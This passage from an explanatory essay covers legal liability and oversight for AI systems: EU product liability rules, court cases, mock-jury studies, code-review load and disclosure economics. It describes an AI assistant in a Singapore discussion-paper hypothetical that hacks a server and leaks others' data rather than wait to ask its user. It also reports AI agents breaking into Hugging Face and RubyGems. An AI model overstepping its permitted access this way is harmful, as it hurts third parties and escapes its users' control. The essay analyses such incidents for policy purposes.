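The Ministry of Justice had already suggested narrowing a new rule to evidence that software generates, leaving out evidence that a device merely records. The rule would cover a Horizon balance but not a text message. This would meet much of Levitt's objection, because the sender and recipient of a text message can usually say whether it is accurate, whereas nobody outside the Post Office could recalculate a Horizon balance. An X-ray tool's score is also generated by software. However, the ministry asked only about criminal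 cases, and the presumption applies in civil cases too.

A different rule would not guarantee that judges took a challenge seriously. In the same debate, Lord Beamish described June Tooby, a postmistress who used an earlier accounting system called Capture. She defended herself in court and gave reasons why the computer was wrong, but the judge would not consider the possibility.

### The European Union's presumptions

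The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, shifts part of the burden to the company that has the evidence. It covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must still prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but does not have to prove carelessness.

Suppose the X-ray tool reported a bedside image as clear although it showed a tumour. If the patient presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results for bedside machines. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The court can also require the developer to present the material in an understandable form rather than hand over, for example, 10,000 pages of raw data.

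If the developer does not comply, the court presumes that the tool was defective. The court presumes the same if the patient shows that the tool did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. So a developer cannot always protect itself by running no tests, because skipping a test that safety law requires could lead to the presumption.

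Once the patient has established a defect, the court also presumes that it caused his injury if the injury is of a kind such a defect typically causes. If proof remains excessively difficult because of technical complexity, he only needs to show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

These changes could alter how the developer behaves before any accident. In the last row of the earlier table, victims prove their case half the time and the developer does not test. If disclosure and presumptions raised the victims' success rate to 70%, the developer's expected cost would be 30 + 0.7 × 50 = 65 with tests and 0.7 × 100 = 70 without them. The developer would then test, but a small rise in the cost of testing would reverse the result.

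Each member state must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Germany's cabinet, for example, approved a bill in December 2025. National laws may differ on some points, such as whether a developer can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. Tools already on the market before the deadline stay under the old rules, though a substantial update can count as a new product, so patients may encounter both sets of rules for years.

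The directive also leaves gaps. Only people can claim under it, not hospitals or other firms. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data, but not a rejected job application. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people who sue for negligence. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and presume a link between a defendant's fault and the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A patient who sues a hospital for negligence must therefore rely on national law.

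Data protection law provides a different kind of access. In the Dun and Bradstreet Austria case, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the customer was entitled to a clear explanation of how the system had used their personal data to reach its result. Saying how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving the customer a complicated formula would not. If a company claims an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

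Such an explanation can help someone decide whether to complain, but it covers only that person's result. A rejected customer might learn that a higher income would have changed the decision without learning how often the system is wrong. The right is also limited to fully automated decisions, though the court ruled in 2023 that a credit score can count as one if a lender relies on it heavily. By the same reasoning, the right might sometimes still apply when a person signs off on the decision.

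### Which firm in the chain

When several firms contribute to a system, the injured person must also find out which one to sue. Jake Moffatt could easily tell that it was Air Canada, whose chatbot had wrongly told him that he could book at full price and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* reports that the airline argued the chatbot was a separate legal entity. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay.

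Moffatt had the decisive evidence, a screenshot of his conversation with the chatbot. He did not need to know who had built the chatbot or why it made the mistake. A patient whose X-ray never reached the right part of a system has no comparable evidence.

Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes the general approach in the United States, where the main restatement of agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, not as an agent in the legal sense. A firm therefore cannot escape responsibility by blaming its software.

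The software's supplier may also be responsible. Derek Mobley alleges that more than 100 employers that used Workday's screening software turned him down, and that the software discriminated against him. A federal court in California let him proceed on the theory that Workday was acting as the employers' agent. In May 2025, the court preliminarily approved a collective action on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated. A collective action can affect what the parties can prove, because a pattern of discrimination may appear only across thousands of rejections, and each applicant sees only their own.

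In 2025, another federal court, in Florida, let a mother proceed with product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies over the death of her 14-year-old son by suicide. According to Observer, the claims concerned the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, rather than the content of its messages. The case settled in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on whether such claims are allowed.

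Suppliers can also try to assign responsibility by contract. According to Dickinson Wright, one of the largest AI providers has updated its commercial terms so that business customers are "solely responsible" when its AI makes a mistake. In the liability model, such a term moves the whole loss to the hospital. The hospital would pay up to 50 more for a tested tool if it could see whether the developer had tested it, so the developer would spend 30 on testing. When the hospital cannot see this, the developer saves 30 by not testing, and the hospital's expected loss rises by 50.

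Such a term binds only the firms that signed the contract, so a patient can still sue either of them. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person. A supplier may promise to reimburse the hospital, but Observer warns that such promises do not prevent a lawsuit and almost certainly have a cap.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority brought lawyers and technologists together to study longer chains. The Business Times describes an example from their May 2026 discussion paper. A woman tells her AI assistant to enrol her at midnight in a class. The server that holds her data is down for maintenance, so the assistant hacks it and exposes other people's personal information. According to its recorded reasoning, it would normally have asked her first, but she was asleep and the class might fill up.

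Negligence law fits this case badly. The company that built the model may never have heard of the server's owner, and the woman could hardly have foreseen a cyberattack. The cause might lie in her instruction, the assistant's safety rules or the model's training. The people whose data leaked would need other firms' logs and code to find out. Earlier cases offer limited help. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a dispute over cryptocurrency trades made at about 250 times the market rate, Singapore's courts examined what the programmer had intended. This worked because the trading program followed its instructions exactly, but an AI agent may do something its programmer never considered.

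When a court cannot tell whose failure caused an accident, each firm also has less reason to prevent one. Suppose a developer, an installer and a hospital could each spend 30 on care to reduce the expected loss by 50. If the court divides the damages equally, each firm's care reduces its own expected liability by only about 17, so none of them spends the 30. Each would spend it if its own liability fell by the full 50.

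### Why separate logs can leave a gap

Complete records inside each firm may not show who was at fault. Observer describes a hypothetical patient who receives the wrong drug after one AI agent helps with the diagnosis, another writes the prescription, and a third checks and dispenses it. Each firm has a log of what its own system did, but none has a record of what passed between the systems, so the logs can all be accurate without explaining the error.

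The hospital's chain of agents overlooked an earlier scan. The first agent's log might read "scan sent" and the second's "scan received, no change found". Both entries are true, but neither shows that the earlier scan was missing.

An investigator would need a record of the handoff itself:

- what the first agent looked for and failed to find
- exactly what it sent, with any warning attached
- what the second agent received and checked before relying on it
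- the software version on each side, and a case number and clock that both firms share

Observer points out that firms have little reason to create this record because it assigns blame. Suppose handoff errors cause 900 of harm a year and the hospital pays for all of it, because it is the only firm the patient can see. A record that allowed the cost to be split fairly among the hospital and two vendors would save the hospital 600 and cost each vendor 300. The vendors will not provide the record voluntarily, but the hospital can require it as a condition of purchase.

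The law can also change vendors' incentives. If every firm in the chain may have to pay the whole 900 when nobody can trace the error, a careful vendor benefits from a record showing that the error was not its own. Under the EU directive, when two or more firms are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. But he must first prove that each is liable, so the rule helps him less when he cannot show whose component was defective.

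### The American bill on hacking by AI agents

On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. American hacking laws generally require intentional or knowing conduct, which is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agents were doing.

Under the bill described in MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, an operator would be liable if it knowingly ran an AI agent that recklessly caused damage by hacking. A developer would be civilly and criminally liable if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could also ask a court for an injunction.

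In MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley defends the idea with the principle "if you break it, you pay for it". That describes strict liability, but the bill's conditions are closer to negligence. A court would have to decide what the developer knew and whether its safeguards were reasonable, and the company would hold the best evidence on both. If liability depended only on what a developer knew, the developer would also have a reason not to investigate what its agents can do. The words "had reason to know" reduce this problem, since a developer that avoided an obvious test could still be liable.

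Victims may not even know which company's agents attacked them, and a right to sue is of little use if they can't identify the defendant. Dickinson Wright describes a May 2026 attack on RubyGems, a registry of software packages. Independent researchers later attributed it to OpenAI agents, partly because some package names contained "oai". OpenAI has said it is investigating.

The bill had not passed by 9 November 2026. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026), a report on a Senate hearing held the day before the announcement, describes Hawley's approach as at odds with the White House and much of his party, which preferred voluntary commitments. Chris Painter, the president of METR, asked for more public information about AI capabilities, safeguards and incidents. That information could also help courts, whatever standard Congress adopts.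 *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) reports that a House Democrat released a separate draft on 7 October, meant to make it easier for people to sue AI developers.

### What stronger liability might cost

In the basic model, making firms pay regardless of fault still gives them a reason to test their agents. The payout per accident is the same whether or not a developer tested, but one that did has half as many accidents, so its total cost is 80 instead of 100. The Business Times objects that an equal payout leaves a company that tested thoroughly as exposed as one that did not, which removes the incentive to test. This is right when the developer cannot afford the damages, or when testing would do little to prevent the accidents it has to pay for.

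Strict liability may also keep products off the market. Suppose the X-ray tool is worth 60 to a hospital and its only costs are testing and accidents. Under negligence, a careful developer spends 30 on testing and can sell the tool for 50, while patients bear an expected loss of 50. Under strict liability, the developer bears that loss too, so it would have to charge at least 80, which is more than the hospital would pay. In this example, strict liability keeps out a product whose total cost exceeds its value.

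If the tool also brings patients benefits worth 40 that the hospital does not pay for, it is worth 100 in total, but strict liability still keeps it off the market. This is a serious concern in medicine, where a developer may have to pay for every cancer its tool misses and earn nothing extra for those it catches. A health system could pay more for tools that detect disease earlier, which would bring the developer's income closer to the tool's full value.

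Another concern about presumptions is that people with weak cases will sue and firms will settle to avoid the expense. Suppose a court presumes carelessness after every accident that the tool causes. A developer that tested has records to show the court and rebuts the presumption 80% of the time, while one that did not test rebuts it 10% of the time. The developer expects to pay 30 + 0.2 × 50 = 40 for testing and damages if it tests, and 0.9 × 100 = 90 in damages if it does not, so it tests. But it pays 10 more than it would if courts never blamed a careful firm.

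Suppose the developer also has a 20% chance each year of facing a claim in which the tool played no part, and that defending such a claim costs 100. This adds 20 to its expected yearly costs whether or not it tests. The extra cost may drive a small developer out of business, though it does not weaken the developer's reason to be careful. A presumption therefore works better if the claimant must first produce some evidence, as in the EU directive, so that a court can dismiss a claim early if nothing suggests that the tool was used on the patient's image.

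The benefit also depends on how well courts can interpret what the developer discloses. If a developer that did not test can produce convincing records that rebut the presumption 70% of the time, its expected cost falls to 0.3 × 100 = 30, against 40 for the developer that tested. Preparing a good defence would then be cheaper than making the tool safer.

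## Blaming the person who signed off

After a missed tumour, the hospital may discipline the radiologist who signed the report. She is easier to identify than the engineer who set the tool's threshold, and the hospital employs her. But punishing her will protect future patients only if she could have caught the error by taking more care.

### What a penalty can change

Holmstrom (1979) showed in *Moral hazard and observability* that a principal should base an agent's pay on extra information as well as the result if, and only if, the information reveals something about the agent's conduct that the result does not. Economists call this the informativeness principle. For example, a repairman's effort affects how long a machine runs, but the machine can also fail because of a part he does not maintain. If the owner can find out which part failed, the repairman should earn more when it was not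 one he maintains.

In symbols, let x be the result, y the extra information and a the agent's effort. Then y is useless if the probability of seeing x and y together can be written as

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) × h(x, a).

Effort appears only in h, which does not contain y, so anyone who knows x learns nothing more about effort from y. Paying the agent according to y would only expose him to luck, and Holmstrom assumes agents dislike risk.

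Suppose two reviewers each check 100 recommendations a month, 10 of which are bad. One can open the patient's file, and she catches 80% of the bad recommendations if she makes an effort and none if she does not. The other sees only a score and catches 5% either way. Effort costs each of them 40 a month, and the hospital fines them 6 for every bad recommendation they let through.

| | Bad recommendations missed with effort | Missed without effort | Her total cost with effort | Her total cost without effort |
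|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer who sees the file | 2 | 10 | 52 | 60 |
| Reviewer who sees only the score | 9.5 | 9.5 | 97 | 57 |

Any fine above 5 gets the first reviewer to make an effort, but it won't work on the second, however large it is, because effort does not change her results. The fine only makes her bear the risk. She loses 57 in an average month and about 86 in a month with 15 bad recommendations. If she expects this, she will demand at least 57 more in pay, so the hospital gains nothing.

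Giving the second reviewer the file would help much more. If each missed recommendation costs the hospital 20, it loses 190 a month with her and 40 with a careful reviewer who has the file. Subtracting 40 for the extra effort makes access to the file worth up to 110 a month. But if the hospital can make her pay the full 20 for each miss without raising her salary, it no longer bears the loss and has little reason to give her the file.

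### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argued that a human operator can similarly protect a technological system by taking the blame for a failure she had little control over. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A light in the control room went out when the system sent a valve the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. But it was stuck open, and cooling water was escaping.

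Operators are sometimes at fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at her phone. Federal investigators named her inattention as the probable cause, but criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about their tendency to stop paying attention. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. Holmstrom's principle supports some penalty for the driver, because her phone use was evidence of how she did her job. It also supports consequences for Uber, which controlled how its drivers worked.

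In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and argued that people usually cannot do what the policies expect of them, such as spotting an algorithm's mistakes. Green also argued that the promise of oversight makes faulty algorithms seem acceptable and lets agencies and vendors shift responsibility to front-line staff. Green proposed that an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case before it went ahead.

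One reply is that naming a person ensures that someone is accountable. A patient who thinks a report is wrong needs somebody who can reopen the case, and investigators need somebody who can explain what happened. Without that person, the hospital might send the patient to the developer, which might send him back. That person can also be given the missing information, as in the example of the patient's file. Green's evidence shows that oversight often works badly, but that may be a reason to equip overseers better rather than remove them.

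The two positions are easier to reconcile if the hospital separates the duty to explain from the penalty. A reviewer who saw only a score could be required to tell an inquiry so, without being fined for missing something in a file she never had. Her account would then be evidence about the hospital's choices. She might be more candid with an outside inquiry than with one run by the hospital that decides whether to renew her contract.

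### How AI advice affects blame

Mock jurors seem to judge a radiologist partly by what the AI found. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues with more than 1,300 members of the public. Participants read about two lawsuits, one over a missed brain bleed and one over a missed abnormality in a patient's chest. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, what it had found and whether participants learned its error rate. The results for the brain bleed were as follows:

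| What participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and participants learned how often its negative results were wrong | 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time, but the AI's finding may still be relevant to her conduct, because a bleed that the AI can detect is more likely to be one a careful radiologist would have seen. How relevant it is depends on how often the AI raises false alarms. If only five in every 100 scans it flags show a bleed, a radiologist who dismisses a flag is right 95% of the time, but the jury sees only a case in which she was wrong. Jurors therefore need the error rate to judge her fairly.

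They also gave credit for evidence of care. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a later experiment by the same group, in which 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% said that she had failed in her duty of care when she had looked at the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when she had also read it before seeing the AI's result. The earlier reading shows that she formed her own view. But a hospital that required two readings would need more of its radiologists' time, and a hurried first reading could look as good in the record as a careful one.

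The effect of AI advice extends beyond American juries. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) analyses answers given in 2023 and 2024 by 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. It includes doctors because German courts rely heavily on the medical experts they appoint. All participants read about a cancer patient who suffered harm after a doctor chose either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy, then rated from 1 to 7 how reasonable the choice was.

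| Dose the doctor chose | AI's advice | American adults | German doctors | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.5 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Standard | Nonstandard | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | 5.2 | 6.1 | 4.8 |
| Nonstandard | Standard | 4.7 | 5.3 | 4.7 |

For both doses, each group rated the doctor higher on average when the AI had recommended the same dose. Some of these differences could be due to chance, such as the one in German doctors' ratings of the standard dose. American adults rated a doctor who agreed with the AI about 0.4 points higher for either dose. An AI's recommendation can therefore partly excuse an unusual treatment, and going against it can weaken the defence that a doctor followed normal practice.

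Participants in these experiments judged short written cases, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and deliberate together. Most malpractice claims also settle before trial. The experiments are therefore better evidence about the direction of the effect than about how often a radiologist would lose in court.

### Judges who could cite a recommendation

Bail decisions in Kentucky offer evidence from real cases. In June 2011 a new state law recommended that judges not require money bail from defendants whom a scoring tool rated as low or moderate risk. Judges already had access to these ratings, and the tool calculated them the same way as before. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

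Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 of these cases from March 2011 to June 2013. The law made no recommendation about high-risk defendants, so they served as a comparison. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%, with no similar rise among high-risk defendants.

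Albright also compared defendants just below and just above the cut-off for high risk, whose scores were almost the same. After the law changed, those just below it were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail. The gap had been 6.5 points before the change, because the "moderate" label itself made a difference. That leaves about 6 points as the effect of the recommendation, or 40% of the 16% rate just above the cut-off. Some judges might have ignored the ratings until the law required judges to consider them. After allowing for this, Albright put the effect at 30% to 40% for these marginal cases.

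Albright suggests that the recommendation made mistakes less harmful to judges. Judges already had access to the ratings, so the recommendation should have changed little if it had only passed on the tool's prediction. Suppose money bail keeps a defendant in jail half the time. Jailing someone harms the judge's reputation by 2 units, and releasing someone who then commits a crime or misses court harms it by 10. The average harm from money bail is 0.5 × 2 = 1, so she demands it when the chance of misconduct is above 10%. If she can share the blame with the legislature and a mistaken release harms her reputation by only 5, she demands money bail only when the chance is above 20%.

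Albright inferred this motive from the decisions and did not measure it. Judges may also have wanted to respect the legislature's wishes, or found it tiresome to give reasons. But *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) describes judges using risk scores to manage their legitimacy in courts under both political and legal pressure.

Judges still made the final decision, and they required money bail in more than half of the low- and moderate-risk cases despite the recommendation. The legislature had also chosen which scores would lead to a recommendation of leniency. It set the limit at scores below 14, which covered about 90% of cases. To match what judges had been doing, it would have needed a limit of 4.

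### When it is safer to follow the AI

The jury results suggest how fear of blame could lead a radiologist to act against her own judgement. Suppose she is deciding whether to order another scan for a possible brain bleed. The scan is in the patient's interest if the chance of a bleed is above 10%. Ordering it means extra time and complaints, a burden to her of 5. If she misses a bleed, the patient sues, and losing the case is a burden to her of 100.

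If the AI flagged the first scan, she has a 75% chance of losing the lawsuit. She protects herself by ordering another scan whenever the chance of a bleed is above 5/75, or about 7%. If she weighs all the evidence, including the flag, and puts the chance of a bleed at 8%, she will order a scan that she thinks the patient does not need.

If the AI found nothing and the jury will hear its error rate, her chance of losing in court is only 33%, so she orders a scan only if she puts the chance that the AI missed something above 15%. If she puts it at 12%, she skips a scan that she thinks the patient needs. In both cases she follows the AI because it is safer for her. Telling juries the error rate makes their judgements better informed, but in this example it also makes accepting a mistaken all-clear safer for her.

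Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that radiologists have reason not to disagree with AI because a mistaken disagreement will count against them, while patients bear the burden of extra tests. It is plausible that the prospect of blame changes what radiologists and judges decide, but none of these studies showed this directly. The mock-jury experiments measured blame without examining how radiologists respond to it, and Albright studied judges' decisions without establishing whether blame was the reason for them.

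Pressure to follow an AI can also do good, since most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. But a hospital that tracks a radiologist's overrides should count all of them. Judging her only by the ones that ended in a lawsuit would leave out every false alarm she dismissed.

### What EU law requires of overseers

The EU's AI Act puts the main duties of oversight on the firms that build and use high-risk systems. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help the overseer stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

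Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The organisation must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The high-risk duties now start in December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. They start in August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which will often include medical devices such as the X-ray tool.

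The Act thus gives duties to the two parties that control what the overseer can see and do, which fits Holmstrom's principle. But an organisation could meet many of these duties without making oversight effective. Neither article sets a minimum time for each case or a share of errors that an overseer must be able to catch. Knowing about over-reliance may not be enough either, since the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment knew that their AI used only the image and still counted the same evidence twice. The two articles leave open whether an overseer is personally to blame after an accident, which national law and her employer will decide.

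EU data protection law also raises the question of whether a human made the decision at all. It restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. In the SCHUFA case, a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the lender had made the decision.

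In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court was concerned that counting only the lender's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in protection, because the woman would have to ask the lender how the score worked, but SCHUFA had that information. The ruling therefore gives duties to the firm that can explain the score, even when an employee of another firm formally refuses the loan.

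The court did not say how heavily a lender must rely on a score. Suppose loan officers depart from it in only five of 1,000 cases. They might be following it blindly, or they might have examined every file and found that the score was nearly always right. A regulator could test which is true by planting files with known errors. If the officers caught few of them, that would be much better evidence of blind reliance than the fact that they rarely override the score.

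### When the work doubles

An overseer who has the file and the authority to refuse also needs time to read. Software companies offer some of the best evidence on this because they record each proposed change to their code and each reviewer's comment on it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of completed changes per engineer within a year.

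| | Before the increase | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes written per active developer each month | 21 | 44 |
| Median size of a change | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer commented | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The number of changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level and the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The figures imply that changes with a human comment grew by about two-thirds, only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers appear to have had a fairly fixed amount of detailed attention to give, and most of the extra changes received little of it.

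*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar decline in a separate data set of 54,000 to 162,000 completed changes per quarter, with human comments per thousand lines of code falling by roughly half from early 2024. This is weaker evidence of inattention than it may seem, because a longer change may not need more comments, and a reviewer can read code carefully and have no comments.

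It is also unclear how much harm the thinner review did. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, and no sign of extra repairs after changes written with AI. AI reviewers may have caught the faults that people used to catch, or human review may have prevented fewer faults than its supporters believed. But these measures would miss security holes and code that becomes hard to maintain, and the results come from one company that was unusually keen on AI.

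*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a disagreement among software developers. Some see human review as the bottleneck, while others want accountable people involved at every step. The software company StrongDM has instructed its AI agents that humans must not review code. If human review catches few faults, that policy may reduce quality only slightly, but the company still needs someone with enough information to explain a failure.

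The earlier example shows why a penalty cannot make up for a lack of time. Suppose the reviewer with access to the file has time to check 100 recommendations a month, but the hospital now sends her 200, of which 20 are bad. If she picks 100 at random and checks those carefully, she catches 8 of the 20, or 40%, and no fine can raise that figure. The 12 she misses are better evidence about whoever set her workload than about her effort.

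She could do better if the tool helped her choose which recommendations to check. If the half it marks as riskiest contains 16 of the 20 bad recommendations, she catches about 13. The hospital would still need to check a sample of the other half.

Even a reviewer with enough time may lack real power to stop an action. If the X-ray tool can book a biopsy before she opens the case, she may press the stop button too late. If approval takes one minute but refusal takes 15 minutes of forms and phone calls, a hospital that counts finished reports per hour penalises her for refusing. The hospital could make the booking wait for her decision and allow for the extra time when it measures her work.

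## Disclosure, audits and insurance as ways to narrow the gap

The developer's files contain much of what a radiologist needs to know before she can refuse a bad recommendation. The hospital can ask the developer to publish its test results, but a developer with poor results has a reason to decline. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained why declining may do the developer little good.

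### What buyers can infer from silence

Suppose three kinds of X-ray tool are equally common. The best is worth $100,000 a year to a hospital, the middle one $60,000 and the worst $30,000. Each developer knows which kind it has and can prove it at no cost.

If nobody publishes any results, hospitals pay the average value of about 63. The developer of the best tool therefore publishes and gets 100. Hospitals then realise that the remaining tools are worth only 45 on average, so the developer of the middling tool publishes too and gets 60. Hospitals now pay 30 for any tool without published results, because only the worst one is left. Economists call this process unravelling. It needs no disclosure law or costly signal, because buyers assume that unpublished results are poor.

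The result depends on several conditions, and the table shows what each developer earns when one of them fails.

| | Best tool | Middling tool | Worst tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions hold | 100 | 60 | 30 |
| Hospitals cannot check the claims | 63 | 63 | 63 |
| Half of developers have never tested their tool (earnings of those that have) | 100 | 60 | 55 |
| Publishing costs 35 | 65 | 45 | 45 |
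| Hospitals assume that a silent developer's tool is average | 100 | 63 | 63 |

When hospitals cannot check the claims, every developer says that its tool is the best, and hospitals learn nothing.

In the third row, a silent developer may be hiding bad results or may have no results at all. Among silent developers' tools, there are three untested tools, worth 63 on average, for every tested tool worth 30, so hospitals pay 55 for a tool whose developer discloses no results. A developer that knows its tool is bad gains 25 by pretending that it never ran the tests. If the law required every developer to test, none could plausibly claim to have no results, and hospitals could again infer that a silent developer has the worst tool.

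If a credible report costs 35, the developer of the middling tool would keep only 25 after paying for it. The developer does better to stay silent and sell at 45. A large vendor can spread the cost of a report over many contracts, so this problem mainly affects small companies, including those with good tools.

The last row assumes that buyers do not wonder why a developer is silent. In a laboratory experiment by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, people were too trusting when someone chose not to disclose a fact. A busy hospital manager may make the same mistake, especially if no vendor publishes the figure she needs and she never thinks to ask for it.

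A legal duty to test and publish would overcome most of these obstacles, though somebody would still have to check the results. Developers object that rivals could then copy a good tool and the people it assesses could learn to trick it.

### When secrecy hides self-interest

These objections are sometimes valid, but a developer with something to hide would raise them too. In 2026 the legal scholars Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg proposed a way to tell when they are valid. They treat organisations that use algorithms for important decisions as agents of the public. They include private lenders and employers because the law gives them public duties, such as not discriminating. Disclosure exposes these organisations to lawsuits and bad publicity, while much of the benefit goes to other people, so the organisations are likely to exaggerate its dangers.

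Cofone and Strandburg define gaming narrowly. Suppose a hospital uses a tool to decide which patients get an early scan, and patients learn that it gives weight to a persistent cough. A patient who invents a cough is gaming the tool, but one who has a cough and makes sure his doctor records it is correcting a possible error. Disclosure can also help people improve their real qualifications, as when a job applicant takes a course that the employer values. Only gaming makes decisions worse, so an organisation that wants secrecy should have to explain why gaming is the likely response to disclosure.

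Their main evidence is the tool's error profile, which counts its mistakes by type and by group. Suppose the tool has assessed 1,000 patients from the city and 1,000 from the countryside:

| | City patients | Rural patients |
|---|---|---|
| Needed an early scan | 200 | 200 |
| Needed one but did not get it | 20 | 80 |
| Got one without needing it | 80 | 20 |
| Overall error rate | 10% | 10% |

The tool is equally accurate for city and rural patients, but among those who need an early scan, it turns away 10% of city patients and 40% of rural patients. The hospital would not discover this difference from the overall error rate.

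If a tool makes few errors of either kind in any group, its designers have probably not neglected the public's interests. Rivals also have the most to gain from copying such a tool, so the trade-secret objection to disclosure is strongest here. The objection that people will game the tool is usually weak, because a tool that is nearly always right tends to rely on things that are hard to fake. Cofone and Strandburg describe a charity that hires people who have volunteered for ten hours a week over five years. Few people who lack commitment would do that to get a job. A charity that asked for only ten hours in total would be easy to fool, but it would hire many of the wrong people even if nobody tried to fool it.

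There are exceptions. Being seen at a gang's hideout may be excellent evidence of membership until the gang learns that the police are watching and moves elsewhere.

If a tool produces many false positives and many false negatives, there is little innovation to protect and little accuracy to lose if people game it. Cofone and Strandburg would therefore generally require extensive disclosure and make the organisation justify using the tool at all. The organisation might be able to justify it if, for instance, the tool makes only a rough first selection before a careful review.

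Tools of middling quality are the hardest to judge. An imbalance between false positives and false negatives can be reasonable, as in criminal trials, where convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. It can also be self-serving. A lender loses money when a borrower defaults but bears little of the harm when it rejects someone who would have repaid. Cofone and Strandburg would require the organisation to explain such an imbalance. If the imbalance has no good explanation, or if errors fall more heavily on one group, they would presume that the organisation must disclose more unless it can show otherwise. They are also less convinced by an organisation that says it needs secrecy to prevent undeserved benefits if it already gives them to many people.

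Disclosure can also be partial. The hospital could publish the tool's error profile without showing patients how to influence its output or rivals how to build it. It could also publish the weight the tool gives to age, which patients cannot change, but show the weight on a reported cough only to a regulator, since patients could misreport a cough.

Error profiles can be hard to measure. As with bail decisions, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, so the hospital might have to scan a random sample of the patients its tool turned away. If a disease is more common in one group, even an unbiased score will usually produce different error rates, so a disparity is a reason to ask questions rather than proof of self-interest. In the example, though, both groups have the same need for scans. The organisation also usually calculates the profile itself, so an outsider has to check it.

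### Auditors who want to be hired again

An auditor is the obvious outsider, but the organisation under audit often chooses and pays the auditor. Suppose an auditor expects to earn a profit of 50 a year from a client for the next five years, and an honest, critical report would bring a 40% chance of losing that client. That report would cost the auditor 100 on average. A false report would cost only 20 on average if it had a 2% chance of being discovered and discovery would cost the auditor 1,000 in lost business.

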